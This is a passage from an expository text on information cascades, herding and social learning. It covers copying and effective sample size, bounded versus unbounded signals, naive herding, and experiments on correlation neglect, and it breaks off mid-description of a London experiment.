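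The same threshold appears when people vote between two candidates. Hisakado and Mori (2009), in *Phase transition and information cascade in a voting model*, assumed that some voters are copycats, who choose each candidate with a probability equal to that candidate's share of the votes so far. This is equivalent to repeating a randomly chosen earlier vote. The candidates' shares settle at the ordinary rate if most voters are independent, and more slowly if at least half are copycats. If every voter is a copycat, the shares settle at a value that depends on chance early votes. The threshold disappears if the independent voters all prefer the same candidate. This is expected if the threshold marks the point where early errors begin to outweigh fresh noise, because independent voters who never disagree add no noise.

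### A hundred reports with heavy copying

If $w = 0.8$, people give their own signals a weight of one fifth. Under shading, the recursion starts at $T_1 = \sigma^2$ and gives $T_2 = 1.8^2\sigma^2 + 0.04\sigma^2 = 3.28\sigma^2$. The average of two reports then has a typical error of 0.91σ, compared with 0.71σ for two independent reports. The typical error of the average falls to 0.68σ after ten reports and 0.44σ after 100.

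| 100 reports, w = 0.8 | Spread of the reports | Naive standard error | True error of the mean | Independent signals that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 1.00σ | 0.100σ | 0.10σ | 100 |
| Outright copying | 0.85σ | 0.085σ | 0.53σ | 3.6 |
| Shading | 0.22σ | 0.022σ | 0.44σ | 5.3 |

Under shading, the naive standard error is about 20 times too small, and the "95%" interval contains the true value in fewer than one case in ten. An analyst who trusted the naive standard error of 0.022σ, and knew how accurate a single signal was, would conclude that the group had pooled about 2,000 independent signals. The group had only 100 signals, and its average is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

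Most of the lost accuracy comes from the excess weight on the first person's signal. Under shading, her signal makes up 43% of the average of all 100 reports, when an equal share would be 1%. The second person's signal makes up less than 5%. Under outright copying, the first signal also accounts for 43% of the reports on average, though the share varies by chance. About 21 of the 100 people report fresh signals, and an average that counted each of those once would have an error of about 0.22σ. The ordinary average has a much larger error because it counts the most repeated signals many times.

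An individual still gains by shading her report toward the earlier ones. The hundredth person's report typically misses by 0.40σ, compared with σ if she had relied on her own signal. But people who use the group's average are worse off, because an independent group would have given them an error of 0.10σ.

### Yes-or-no reports

When people choose between two options, an analyst usually estimates the standard error from the share who chose one of them:

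$$\text{naive standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{share}\times(1-\text{share})}{n}}$$

The standard error is zero for a unanimous sample, as it was for the 100 diners at A, and a single dissenter among 100 people raises it to only one percentage point.

In the binary cascade model, with signals that are right 70% of the time, either of these results can occur when A is the worse option. If we reran the queue many times with new people, nearly everyone would end up at the better restaurant in 84.5% of the runs and at the worse one in the rest. The share choosing the better restaurant would therefore have a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points across runs. Within any one run, the analyst would see almost no variation, because the average correlation between two people's choices is close to 1, which makes $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ close to zero.

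The effective sample size is then about one choice. This is slightly more information than it sounds, because one choice made late in the queue gives the same odds, 49 to 9, as two independent signals that agree.

### Diversity and collective error

The identity used earlier to find the sample variance has a second life in writing about the wisdom of crowds. Divided by $n$ and rearranged, it becomes the *diversity prediction theorem*:

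$$\underbrace{(\bar{x}-\text{truth})^2}_{\text{collective error}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\text{truth})^2}_{\text{average individual error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{diversity}}$$

The name comes from the social scientist Scott Page. Machine-learning researchers call the same identity the ambiguity decomposition, which *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) traces to a 1995 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby on averaging the outputs of several models. The identity is true of any list of numbers, so the reports don't have to be independent or unbiased.

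The theorem guarantees only that the collective error is never greater than the average individual error, as *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses. Diversity appears with a minus sign, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that people sometimes read the theorem as proof that more diversity means a smaller collective error. But diversity is hard to change while keeping the average individual error fixed. If one person raises her estimate by 500 seats and another lowers his by 500, the average estimate stays the same, so any change in diversity is matched by an equal change in the average individual error.

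Reducing diversity doesn't make the average more accurate either. Suppose the hall in the earlier example really has 1,950 seats. The 100 estimates average 1,900 with a standard deviation of 300, so the collective error is 50², or 2,500, and diversity is 90,000. The average individual error is the sum of the two, 92,500. If everyone then hears the average and moves halfway towards it, diversity falls to 22,500 and the average individual error to 25,000, but the average is still 1,900 and the collective error is still 2,500. The naive standard error falls from 30 seats to 15, so the "95%" interval shrinks from 1,841 to 1,959, which contains the true number, to 1,871 to 1,929, which doesn't.

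*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports much the same pattern in the laboratory. When participants saw other people's answers, their own answers became much less diverse, but the collective error did not fall significantly.

In that example everyone formed an estimate before hearing the average. When people shade one after another, the average itself gets worse. With 100 reports and $w = 0.8$, shading reduces the average individual error from $\sigma^2$ to $0.24\sigma^2$, but it reduces diversity more, from $0.99\sigma^2$ to $0.05\sigma^2$. The collective error, which is the difference between the two, therefore rises from $0.01\sigma^2$ to $0.19\sigma^2$. Outright copying leaves the average individual error at $\sigma^2$ and reduces diversity to $0.72\sigma^2$, so the collective error is $0.28\sigma^2$.

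A bias that everyone shares adds to the collective error whether or not anyone copies. Page gives the expected collective error as the square of the average bias, plus the average variance divided by $n$, plus $(n-1)/n$ times the average covariance. The last two terms sum to the variance of the mean, derived at the start of this section. A bias that is the same for everyone does not affect the spread.

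### Why close agreement doesn't prove copying

The expected sample variance, $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, can be small because $\rho$ is large or because $\sigma^2$ is small. If a hundred people each count the seats in the hall, their reports will agree almost perfectly, and the naive standard error will be about right. Someone who heard only the numbers couldn't tell these people from a hundred who had repeated a rumour with small variations.

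A wide spread doesn't rule out shared errors either. Estimates with a standard deviation of 300 seats could come from independent people whose typical error is 300 seats, or from people whose typical error is 424 seats and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of 100 estimates has a typical error of 30 seats in the first case and about 300 in the second.

To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs evidence from outside the reports, such as the true answers to similar questions or a good estimate of how much independent people would disagree. Election polls are unusual because sampling theory predicts how much independent polls should differ.

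## Does the group find the truth in the end?

In the binary model, a crowd whose signals are each right 70% of the time stays wrong forever in about 15% of cases. That result assumes that all signals are equally convincing and that people can show what they know only by choosing between two options. If either assumption changes, the group may be certain to find the truth eventually, though it can take an extremely long time.

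### Bounded and unbounded signals

Suppose that each diner's evidence is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and that higher numbers favour A. Bikhchandani and colleagues give two examples of how likely each number might be:

| | Density if A is better | Density if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded signals | 1/2 + s | 3/2 − s |
| Unbounded signals | 2s | 2 − 2s |

A signal multiplies the odds on A by the ratio of the two densities. In the first row, this ratio runs from 1/3 to 3, so no diner has evidence stronger than 3 to 1. In the second row, it is $s/(1-s)$, which has no limit. A signal of 0.99 multiplies the odds by 99, and one of 0.999 multiplies them by 999. Signals are *bounded* if there is a limit to how convincing any one can be, and *unbounded* if there is no limit in either direction.

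With the unbounded signals, every choice adds 2 to the odds on the chosen option. If the odds on A are $R$ to 1, the next diner chooses A unless her signal is below $1/(1+R)$. She chooses A with probability $1-1/(1+R)^2$ if A is better and $R^2/(1+R)^2$ if B is better. Seeing her choose A multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, $(R+2)/R$, so the new odds are $R+2$. With the bounded signals, the same calculation gives new odds of $R(3R+7)/(5R+1)$, which are below 3 if $R$ is below 3.

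| People who have all chosen A | Odds on A, bounded signals | Odds on A, unbounded signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 11 |
| 10 | 2.98 | 21 |
| 100 | just under 3 | 201 |

If the 101st diner goes to B in the unbounded case, the odds on B go from 201 to 1 against to slightly better than 2 to 1 in favour. Her choice outweighs those of the hundred diners who conformed because she would have left the crowd only if her own evidence for B were stronger than 201 to 1.

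### Why the social belief settles, and where

Smith and Sørensen proved that wrong herds can arise only if signals are bounded. Their argument relies on the social belief being a *martingale*, meaning that its expected value after the next choice equals its value now. This holds because an outsider who expected the next choice to raise her belief should have raised it already. In the unbounded example, suppose the belief in A is 75%. The next diner goes to A with probability 27/32, which raises the belief to 5/6, and to B with probability 5/32, which lowers it to 3/10, so the expected belief is still 75%.

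A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must eventually settle on a value. If the belief swung between 40% and 60% forever, a gambler could repeatedly buy bets on A at 40 cents and sell them at 60, making unlimited profits at fair prices while risking only a limited loss. The martingale convergence theorem rules this out.

The belief can settle only where further choices no longer move it. Suppose that signals are unbounded and the belief settles at 90% for A. Each new diner would then have a roughly constant chance of holding evidence for B stronger than 9 to 1, so her choice would still be informative. An outsider who saw endlessly many choices, all about equally informative, would become certain, which contradicts the assumption. The belief must therefore settle at 0% or 100%. It can't become certain of the wrong option, because when a correct Bayesian gives A a 99.9% chance of being better,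 A is worse only one time in a thousand.

When signals are bounded, the group's belief can stop changing before it reaches certainty. In the bounded example, once the odds reach 3 to 1, no diner can have evidence strong enough to go against the crowd, so her choice carries no information.

### Limit cascades

In the bounded example, the odds approach but never reach 3 to 1. A diner with strong enough evidence for B would always go there, so nobody is ever in a cascade. But the chance that the next diner has such evidence eventually falls by about three-eighths with each diner who conforms, fast enough that a wrong herd may never end. Economists call this a *limit cascade*. The social belief approaches a value short of certainty, and everyone eventually makes the same choice, which may be wrong.

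The odds here always eventually approach 3 to 1 in favor of one option or the other, so the herd is right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a diner deciding on her own. These odds stay well below the 9 to 1 that the Two-Signal Principle would allow.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could show whether overwhelming evidence is extremely rare or doesn't exist at all, so they treat the choice between bounded and unbounded signals as largely a matter of convenience. They also describe a model in which unbounded signals are not enough for the group to find the truth. In this model, people don't know how well informed the others are and guard against the worst case. Someone thinking of leaving the crowd worries that its members know a great deal, so she may stay even when her own evidence is very strong.

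### Finer choices reveal more

Banerjee noted that people reveal their evidence when they are penalized according to the size of their error. In the example where signals are right 70% of the time, each diner could instead announce a probability that A is better and receive a penalty equal to the square of her error. The group would then learn as quickly as if the diners had shown one another their signals.

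Economists call actions *responsive* if even a small difference in belief changes them. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, Ali (2018) proved that responsiveness is enough for a group to learn the truth eventually, whatever signals its members receive. Lee (1993) found that when people have binary signals and squared-error penalties, wrong cascades can arise whenever the number of options is finite.

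A continuous range of options can also fail if its upper limit is too low. Suppose diners may announce how likely they think A is to be better, but nobody may announce more than 75%. Once three more signals have favoured A than B, the next diner's belief in A is 84.5% even if her own signal favours B, so she announces 75% whatever she has seen. If B is better, the group gets stuck at 75% for A with probability (3/7)³, or about 8%.

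Adding options usually helps, but an attractive compromise can make matters worse if people settle on it before they have revealed much.

A group can also recover from wrong herds by combining its answers to many related questions. Haddadan and Gao have people compare pairs of items from a hidden ranking, with a separate queue for each pair. With 100 restaurants and signals that are right 70% of the time, roughly one herd in six is wrong, but the best restaurant still wins about 84 of its 99 comparisons on average, and the worst wins about 15. Haddadan and Gao proved that the comparisons can yield a short list containing the best items, but a pair whose herd is wrong stays wrong however many people join.

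### More than two states, and people who want different things

With three or more states, unbounded signals are a much stronger requirement than with two. Chen describes investors deciding whether to buy a large amount of an asset that is undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued. Buying pays off if the asset is undervalued, and also if it is overvalued, because there may be a bubble that investors can ride. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and each investor sees the true number plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.

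A very low signal makes undervaluation almost certain, and a very high one makes overvaluation almost certain, but no signal makes fair value almost certain. The strongest evidence for fair value is a signal of exactly 2, which raises its odds by a factor of only 1.65 if the other two states are equally likely. In that case, everyone buys regardless of their signal if the initial probability of fair value is below about 38%.

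Chen shows that adding a third action can solve the problem. If investors can also sell a small amount, and doing so is best when the asset is overvalued, they learn the right action from any starting probabilities. For each of the three actions, some signals then give arbitrarily strong evidence that it is not the best. Chen calls this property *escapability* and proves that without it, a group can herd on a wrong action from at least some starting probabilities.

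*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related condition that guarantees learning. For any two options, signals must be able to make the states that favour the first arbitrarily likely relative to those that favour the second. Normally distributed signals meet this condition if the states are ordered and people's preference between any two options switches at most once as the state rises. Chen's first example violates this limit on switching because buying is best in the lowest and highest states and worst in the middle.

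In another of Chen's examples, one action is right in both outer states and another is right in the middle state. If the outer states start out exactly equally likely, the group can herd on the wrong action. With almost any other starting probabilities at which signals still affect choices, the group learns which state is true.

Differences in taste can stop learning even when everyone still uses their own signals. Suppose restaurant A serves either spicy or mild food, half the diners want spicy food, half want mild, and nobody can tell who wants which. If signals are right 70% of the time and A is equally likely to serve either kind of food, half of all diners choose A whichever kind it serves, so later diners learn nothing about the food from those choices. In the version of their paper published in 2000, Smith and Sørensen called this *confounded learning* and showed that beliefs can converge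 to such a point, where each type of diner still splits between the two restaurants.

### Certain to learn, but slowly

In the earlier example with unbounded signals, the social belief is certain to reach the truth. If A is better, there is a 64% chance (exactly $2/\pi$) that nobody ever chooses B. But if B is better, the chance that the first $n$ people all choose A is about $1/(\pi n)$, which is 1 in 315 for 100 people and 1 in 3,100 for 1,000. Adding these chances over all $n$ gives a lower bound on the expected number of wrong choices, and the sum is infinite, like $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ The number of wrong choices is finite with probability 1, but occasional very long wrong herds make the average infinite.

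Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found a general test for whether this average is finite. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a person's signal alone would put the chance that A is better at $x$ or less. If signals are symmetric between the options, the expected number of wrong choices is finite exactly when

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{F(x)}\,dx < \infty$$

A rough calculation shows where the integral comes from. Suppose a herd has formed on A and an outsider still gives B a small chance $x$ of being better. The next person leaves the herd only if her own signal alone puts A's chance below about $x$, which happens with probability proportional to $F(x)$. If she conforms, $x$ shrinks by a fraction that is also proportional to $F(x)$. Lowering $x$ by a small amount $dx$ therefore takes a number of people proportional to $dx/(xF(x))$. Each is wrong with probability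 $x$, so together they add an amount proportional to $dx/F(x)$ to the expected number of wrong choices.

If $F(x)$ behaves like $x^\alpha$ near zero, the integral is finite only for $\alpha$ below 1. The example with unbounded signals has $F(x) = x$, so $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and the integral is infinite. As the table shows, strong evidence must be common for the integral to be finite.

| Signals | People with evidence of at least 99 to 1 | Odds on A after a million people all choose it | Expected number of wrong choices |
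|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded example | none | just under 3 | infinite |
| Normal, each right 69% of the time | 1 in 47,000 | about 260 | infinite |
| Unbounded example (α = 1) | 1 in 50 | about 2 million | infinite |
| Thicker tails (α = 1/2) | 1 in 8 | about 400 billion | finite |

Rosenberg and Vieille also proved that learning is equally efficient whether people see every earlier choice or only the last one.

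The result for normal signals comes from Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*. They measured learning by the logarithm of the odds, which grows in proportion to the number of people if everyone can see all the signals. They proved that it always grows more slowly when people see only choices, although some signal distributions come arbitrarily close to proportional growth. With normal signals it grows only as $\sqrt{\log t}$ after $t$ people, so the million choices in the table carry about as much information as 11 signals seen directly.

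The expected time until the group's last mistake depends on how often people receive strong signals. The crowd rarely switches sides many times, whatever the signals, so a long delay requires at least one long run of identical choices, which may be right or wrong. With normally distributed signals, even the first mistake can come after such a long run of correct choices that the expected time until the last mistake is infinite. If strong signals are frequent enough, the expected time is finite, which disproved an earlier conjecture that it is always infinite.

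### Can a planner speed it up?

Hiding early choices helped the queue in the binary model, and it can help with unbounded signals too. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) give an example in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* in which almost everyone's signal is right two times in three and a few people know the truth. Hiding the first person's choice from the second cuts the chance of a wrong herd from about 33% to 26%. But they prove that when $F(x)$ behaves like $x^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ of 1 or more, no policy of hiding or revealing past choices can make the expected number of wrong choices finite.

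Someone who receives precise information about the crowd will mostly follow it, so her choice reveals little about her own signal. If the information is vague, her choice will reveal more, but she will also make more mistakes. A planner could make the expected number of mistakes finite by dictating how people respond to their signals, but each person instead chooses what is best for herself.

Brandl and colleagues proved that a planner who pays people to go against the crowd would have to keep offering infinitely many people payments almost as large as the value of a correct choice. The amount actually paid could still be as small as the planner likes, because the offers apply only when the crowd's choice is very probably right, and hardly anyone then has strong enough evidence against it to accept.

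### When people mishear one another

Finely graded actions reveal signals only if others can observe them accurately. *How Fast do Rational Agents Learn?* (Vives, 1993) studies traders who learn from a market price that imperfectly reflects other traders' information. The typical error in what they learn from prices over $n$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/6}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the average of $n$ independent signals.

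*Learning from others and herding* (Vives, 2009) sets out a simpler version of the model that gives the same rate. Suppose people take turns estimating the number of seats in a concert hall. Each person has a private signal with a typical error of 300 seats, combines it correctly with what she has heard, and reports her best estimate. Everyone after her hears the report with a further random error of 300 seats.

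Let $\tau$ be the precision of the public information, measured as the number of independent signals that would be equally informative. The next person gives her own signal a weight of $1/(1+\tau)$. To recover that signal from her report, listeners have to divide by this weight, which multiplies the error in what they heard by $1+\tau$. Her report therefore adds

$$\frac{1}{1+(1+\tau)^2}$$

to the public precision. When $\tau$ is large, this is about $1/\tau^2$. Solving $d\tau/dt = 1/\tau^2$ gives $\tau^3 \approx 3t$, so public precision grows as the cube root of the number of people. For a private signal of precision $\tau_\varepsilon$ and a hearing error of precision $\tau_u$, the general result is

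$$\tau \approx \left(3\,\tau_u\,\tau_\varepsilon^2\,t\right)^{1/3}$$

After 1,000 people, the public information is worth about 13 signals, and after 8,000 people about 28. If people heard each other's reports more clearly, it would be worth more, but it would still grow only with the cube root of the number of people. By the thousandth report, people put 7% of the weight on their own signals and 93% on the public estimate. Their reports typically lie within about 22 seats of that estimate, although the estimate is off by about 82 seats.

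Learning slows down but never stops. If public precision levelled off, people would keep giving their own signals a fixed weight, and every report would add a fixed amount of information, so precision would keep rising. If a fixed share of people in each round know the exact answer, precision grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Precision does level off if people have to buy their signals and even the first small amount of precision has a positive marginal cost, because public information eventually becomes good enough that nobody buys a signal.

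People who see only the average of past choices can't separate the early choices from the later ones they influenced, so early errors persist. Larson (2011) showed that the group's precision may grow as fast as the number of people or only as fast as its logarithm, depending on how quickly old choices drop out of the average.

When people see only how many others chose each option, the minority can even be the better guide. In a model by Callander and Hörner that Vives describes, tourists and better-informed locals arrive at two restaurants in random order, and nobody can tell them apart. If tourists outnumber locals and the locals are sufficiently better informed, a lone diner in one restaurant is more likely to be right than the crowd in the other, because she may be a local who arrived late and ignored the crowd.

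### When imitation makes a herd more informative

In the models so far, people who copy reveal less of what they know. In *Informative Imitation*, Antić and Pei (2026) describe conditions under which more copying makes a herd better evidence. People decide in turn whether to try a new restaurant or stay at home. Some would enjoy going even if it were bad, while choosy people go only if they think it is probably good. A few people know for certain whether it is good. Everyone can see how many of the last few people went, but not why they went or how long the run has lasted.

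Suppose half the people always go to a restaurant and the other half are choosy. One person in five knows the quality, and everyone sees the last five choices. If choosy people who don't know the quality always stay at home, each person goes with probability 60% if the restaurant is good and 50% if it is bad, so five visits in a row multiply the odds that it is good by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Suppose these choosy people instead go whenever they see five visits in a row. Such a run never ends at a good restaurant, but at a bad one each new person has a 10% chance of being choosy and informed, and ending it. Eventually, people deciding about a good restaurant always see five visits in a row, while people deciding about a bad one see them only 14% of the time, so seeing them multiplies the odds that it is good by 7.2.

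Imitation keeps a run going long enough for informed people to test it, so a run that lasts is good evidence that none of them had a reason to stop it. Each imitator therefore makes imitation more worthwhile for others. There can be one equilibrium in which uninformed choosy people imitate and another in which they don't, and everyone does at least as well in the one with imitation.

The effect disappears if people see only the last choice. It can also reverse if people find out that the restaurant exists only by seeing someone go or by learning about its quality directly. The first visitor after a lull, when there was nobody to see, must then have learned about the quality directly, so a run of visits that starts with her is especially good evidence. Imitation makes lulls rarer, and losing these informed starts outweighs the gain from longer runs if most people would go anyway and few are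 informed.

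## What happens when people forget that others were copying too?

In the binary model, a long run of identical choices carries only as much information as two signals, and an outsider who counts every choice as a separate signal becomes far too confident. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, asked what happens when the people in the queue make the same mistake. Their naive followers understand that earlier people acted on private signals, but overlook that those people were also learning from one another. Eyster and Rabin attribute this to inattention rather than to an active belief that the others ignored the crowd.

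When people can only choose between A and B, the mistake doesn't change what anyone does. A naive person follows the crowd once the lead reaches two, just as a rational person would, so a naive crowd is right as often as a rational one. But every new choice makes naive people more confident. The newspaper review that would break a cascade among rational people would hardly affect naive people who have seen 100 diners choose A.

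### How early signals gain weight

The mistake does more damage when people report exactly how likely they think it is that A is better. A rational person then needs only the latest report, which already reflects every earlier signal. She multiplies the odds in that report by the strength of her own signal. A naive person treats every earlier report as a separate signal and multiplies the odds from all of them together.

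Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Let $s_t$ be the log-odds that person $t$'s signal alone would give A, and let $a_t$ be the log-odds she reports. If the two restaurants start at even odds, then

$$\text{rational:}\quad a_t = a_{t-1} + s_t, \qquad\qquad \text{naive:}\quad a_t = \sum_{\tau<t} a_\tau + s_t$$

Under either rule, the first person reports $s_1$ and the second reports $s_1+s_2$. The third naive person adds both reports to her own signal and gets $2s_1+s_2+s_3$. She has counted the first signal twice, once from each report. The fourth person counts it four times, once from each of the first two reports and twice from the third.

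In general, let $P_t$ be the sum of all the reports that person $t$ sees. The next person sees those reports plus $a_t = P_t + s_t$, so

$$P_{t+1} = 2P_t + s_t$$

Each new report therefore doubles the weight of every signal already in the sum. Person $t$ gives weight $2^{t-1-\tau}$ to the signal of an earlier person $\tau$, and weight 1 to her own.

| Person | Weight on each signal, from the first to her own | Total weight | Effective sample size |
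|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 512 | 3.0 |

With unequal weights, the effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the tenth person this is 512²/87,382, or about 3. It never rises above 3, however many people follow, because the first signal always has half the weight, the second a quarter, and so on. The tenth person thinks she has 512 signals' worth of evidence. She has her own signal and reports based on nine others, but she weights them so unevenly that together they are about as informative as three equally weighted signals.

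If all signals are equally strong, the first person's signal alone decides the outcome in a naive crowd, which takes every report at face value. That signal carries as much weight as all the others combined, so later evidence can at most leave someone undecided. When each signal is right 70% of the time, the crowd is also right 70% of the time, no better than one person alone. It would be right 84.5% of the time if its members could only choose between A and B. Finer reports would let rational people pool all their signals, but here they lead naive people to count more of the evidence twice.

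### Certain of the wrong answer

A rational person is rarely both confident and wrong. If she starts out thinking the two restaurants are equally likely to be the better one, and B is in fact better, the chance that she becomes at least 99% sure of A is at most 1 in 99. Eyster and Rabin show that this limit follows from Bayes' rule alone, so it holds whatever she has seen and however other people behave.

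Naive people can break this limit even when conditions favour learning. Eyster and Rabin simulated the unbounded signals from the earlier example and let people report their exact beliefs. The naive crowd became certain of the wrong answer about 11% of the time, which never happens to a rational crowd. By the tenth report, 11.2% of naive people gave the right answer a chance of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of rational people. Only 0.3% of naive people still gave it a chance between 5% and 95%.

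Strong signals may never correct a naive crowd, because its confidence grows too fast. Suppose earlier reports make the odds on A look like 9 to 1, and the next two people receive signals that favour neither side. Later people infer odds of 81 to 1 and then 6,561 to 1, although nobody has learned anything. A signal of 9 to 1 for B would bring a rational crowd back to even odds, but the naive crowd would need one of 81 to 1 after the first person and 6,561 to 1 after the second. Signals that strong do exist, but the ones needed become rare so quickly that there is a positive chance that none ever comes in time.

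Confidence that stays moderate can even be a sign that the crowd is wrong. Suppose the first person reports odds of 9 to 1 on A and everyone after her reports the same. The fourth person sees three such reports and naively multiplies them to get 729 to 1. For her to report only 9 to 1, her own signal must have been 81 to 1 in favour of B. The fifth person's signal must have been 729 to 1 for B. So if naive reports stay near 90% for long, many people's own signals must have favoured B.

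Observing others can leave naive people worse off than if they knew nothing. If the penalty is the fourth power of a person's error, someone who always reports 50% loses 1/16, while members of the simulated crowd eventually lose about 1/9 on average. Eyster and Rabin also consider three people who take turns forever and receive a new signal each turn. Each would learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but all three may become certain of the wrong answer.

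The problem disappears if each person sees only the report just before hers. The first signal then reaches her only once, so she can't count it twice, and she does exactly what a rational person would do, though without understanding why.

### Subtracting what others have already counted

When people report one at a time, a rational person needs only the latest report, because it already contains the information in the earlier ones. *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* (Eyster and Rabin, 2014) showed that in most other arrangements, a rational person has to *anti-imitate* some of the people she observes. This means that if one of them gives a higher report and all the others stay the same, she lowers her own estimate.

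Suppose a restaurant guide puts the odds on A at 5 to 1. Two diners read it, and each then gets a private signal and reports odds of 2 to 1 without hearing the other. A newcomer who sees all three reports and multiplies them gets 20 to 1. But each diner started from the guide's 5 to 1, so each must have received a signal that favoured B by 2.5 to 1. The correct odds on A are

$$5 \times \frac{1}{2.5} \times \frac{1}{2.5} = \frac{2\times 2}{5} = \frac{4}{5}$$

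All three reports favour A, but together they make B slightly more likely to be better. Both diners had already taken the guide's report into account, so the newcomer multiplies their odds for A together and divides once by the guide's odds to avoid counting that report twice. If the guide had favoured A less strongly and the diners had still given the same odds, she would think A more likely to be better than she does now.

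Eyster and Rabin found more extreme examples when several people report at once. Suppose three people each report a 60% chance that A is better, and three more, who have seen those reports but not one another's, also say 60%. The first three reports together gave odds of 27 to 8 on A, so each person in the second group must have had a signal of 9 to 4 for B to report only 60%, or 3 to 2. Although all six reports favour A, the correct odds on A are therefore 8 to 27, a probability of about 23% (the paper puts it at 25%).

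Another of their models concerns doctors who can see what earlier doctors prescribed but not how the patients fared. A good drug cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. One doctor keeps prescribing a drug after her patient recovers, and 31 later doctors follow her. The later prescriptions add no information, because a doctor who trusts the first one would keep prescribing the drug even after five failures of her own. A rational newcomer knows this and gives up the drug after six failures. If she counted each of the 32 doctors as having seen a recovery, she would persist through 188 failures.

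Such errors can last even when people overcount one another's reports only slightly. Eyster and Rabin considered people who never subtract earlier reports to correct for copying, and who treat a group of recent reports as slightly more than one independent piece of evidence. Even if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, such a crowd has a positive chance of becoming certain of the wrong answer, under some mild conditions on how people use those signals.

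### Other ways to misread a crowd

In the models above, people count a signal again when it reaches them through someone else's report. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) studied *persuasion bias*, in which people who keep talking to one another treat repeated opinions as new information. Someone who talks to many people then gains influence whether or not she knows more.

Suppose ten people each start with an equally good estimate of the number of seats in a concert hall. One of them talks to everyone, and the other nine talk only to her. In each round, everyone adopts the average of their own estimate and those they hear. They eventually agree on a weighted average of their first estimates, in which the central person's counts for 36% and each of the others for about 7%. Their consensus is as accurate as the average of 5.8 independent estimates.

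Persuasion bias and naive herding have different effects when people share a public source. If everyone has read the same guidebook and knows that the others have too, a naive follower won't count it again when others act on it. Someone with persuasion bias becomes a little more convinced each time she hears it. The evidence on such averaging in networks is mixed. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, cite a network experiment in which a version of the averaging rule fitted people's behaviour better than any model that included some rational people. But Enke and Zimmermann cite a direct test of persuasion bias that found only partial support.

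In *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification*, Bohren (2016) modeled a group in which some people see only their own signal, while others also see what happened before. People may misjudge how common each kind is, and so overestimate or underestimate how much new information each choice contains. Small errors do no lasting harm. But if people greatly overestimate the new information, a wrong belief can become entrenched, and if they greatly underestimate it, their beliefs stay fragile and never settle.

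In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) model people who differ in taste and are slightly wrong about how common each taste is. When the unknown state can take a continuous range of values, even a tiny error can make everyone certain of the same value, whatever the true one is. The group is less sensitive to such errors when the state has fewer possible values.

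### Do people count the same evidence twice?

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested directly, without a queue, for *correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating reports that share a source as independent evidence. They paid people to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, produced independent estimates that were right on average. A control group saw all four estimates. The other participants saw A's estimate and three reports, each averaging A's estimate with that of B, C or D. The instructions explained exactly how the reports were calculated.

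In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Anyone could recover the original numbers by doubling each of the last three and subtracting 12. The original numbers average 7.75, but someone who averages the numbers on the screen gets about 9.9, because A's estimate then counts for five-eighths of the result.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person on a scale where 0 meant recovering the original estimates correctly and 1 meant taking the reports at face value. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 in the control group. Tripling the payments hardly changed the result (0.65 against 0.02), and people did not improve over the ten rounds. Participants differed widely, however. When the researchers sorted them into three types, about 14% were nearly correct, while 69% came close to taking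 the reports at face value.

Enke and Zimmermann also found the error in more realistic settings. When people traded assets after seeing the same kinds of reports, prices rose too high or fell too low, in the direction expected from double counting. People also made the error when forecasting German economic growth from two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts.

Most participants could do the arithmetic but did not realise they needed to. In a simpler version of the task, the median score was 0.00. According to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, drawing attention to the shared source and the independent signals behind the reports also had large effects.

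People make a similar mistake with written sources. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had people read several articles that agreed. Readers were about as confident in the conclusion when the articles all cited the same primary source as when they cited different ones, even right after saying that a consensus among independent sources is more believable.

Readers may still consider where claims come from. Two economists quoted in different articles might both have used the same government figures, so citing both would add little. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tested this explanation in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*. They found the illusion when it was unclear whether the primary sources were independent. When they made the independence clear and included a case with no consensus for comparison, people gave more weight to claims that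 rested on several sources than to claims that rested on one.

### One at a time or four at a time

Eyster and colleagues tested what happens when people who double count go on to influence others, which neither of these designs shows. Each of 168 students in London received a number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 simulated coin flips, and had to estimate the sum of her own number and the numbers of everyone before her. She could see all the earlier estimates and earned more the closer her own was to the true sum. A student who assumed that the others had calculated correctly needed only addition and subtraction, not Bayes' rule.

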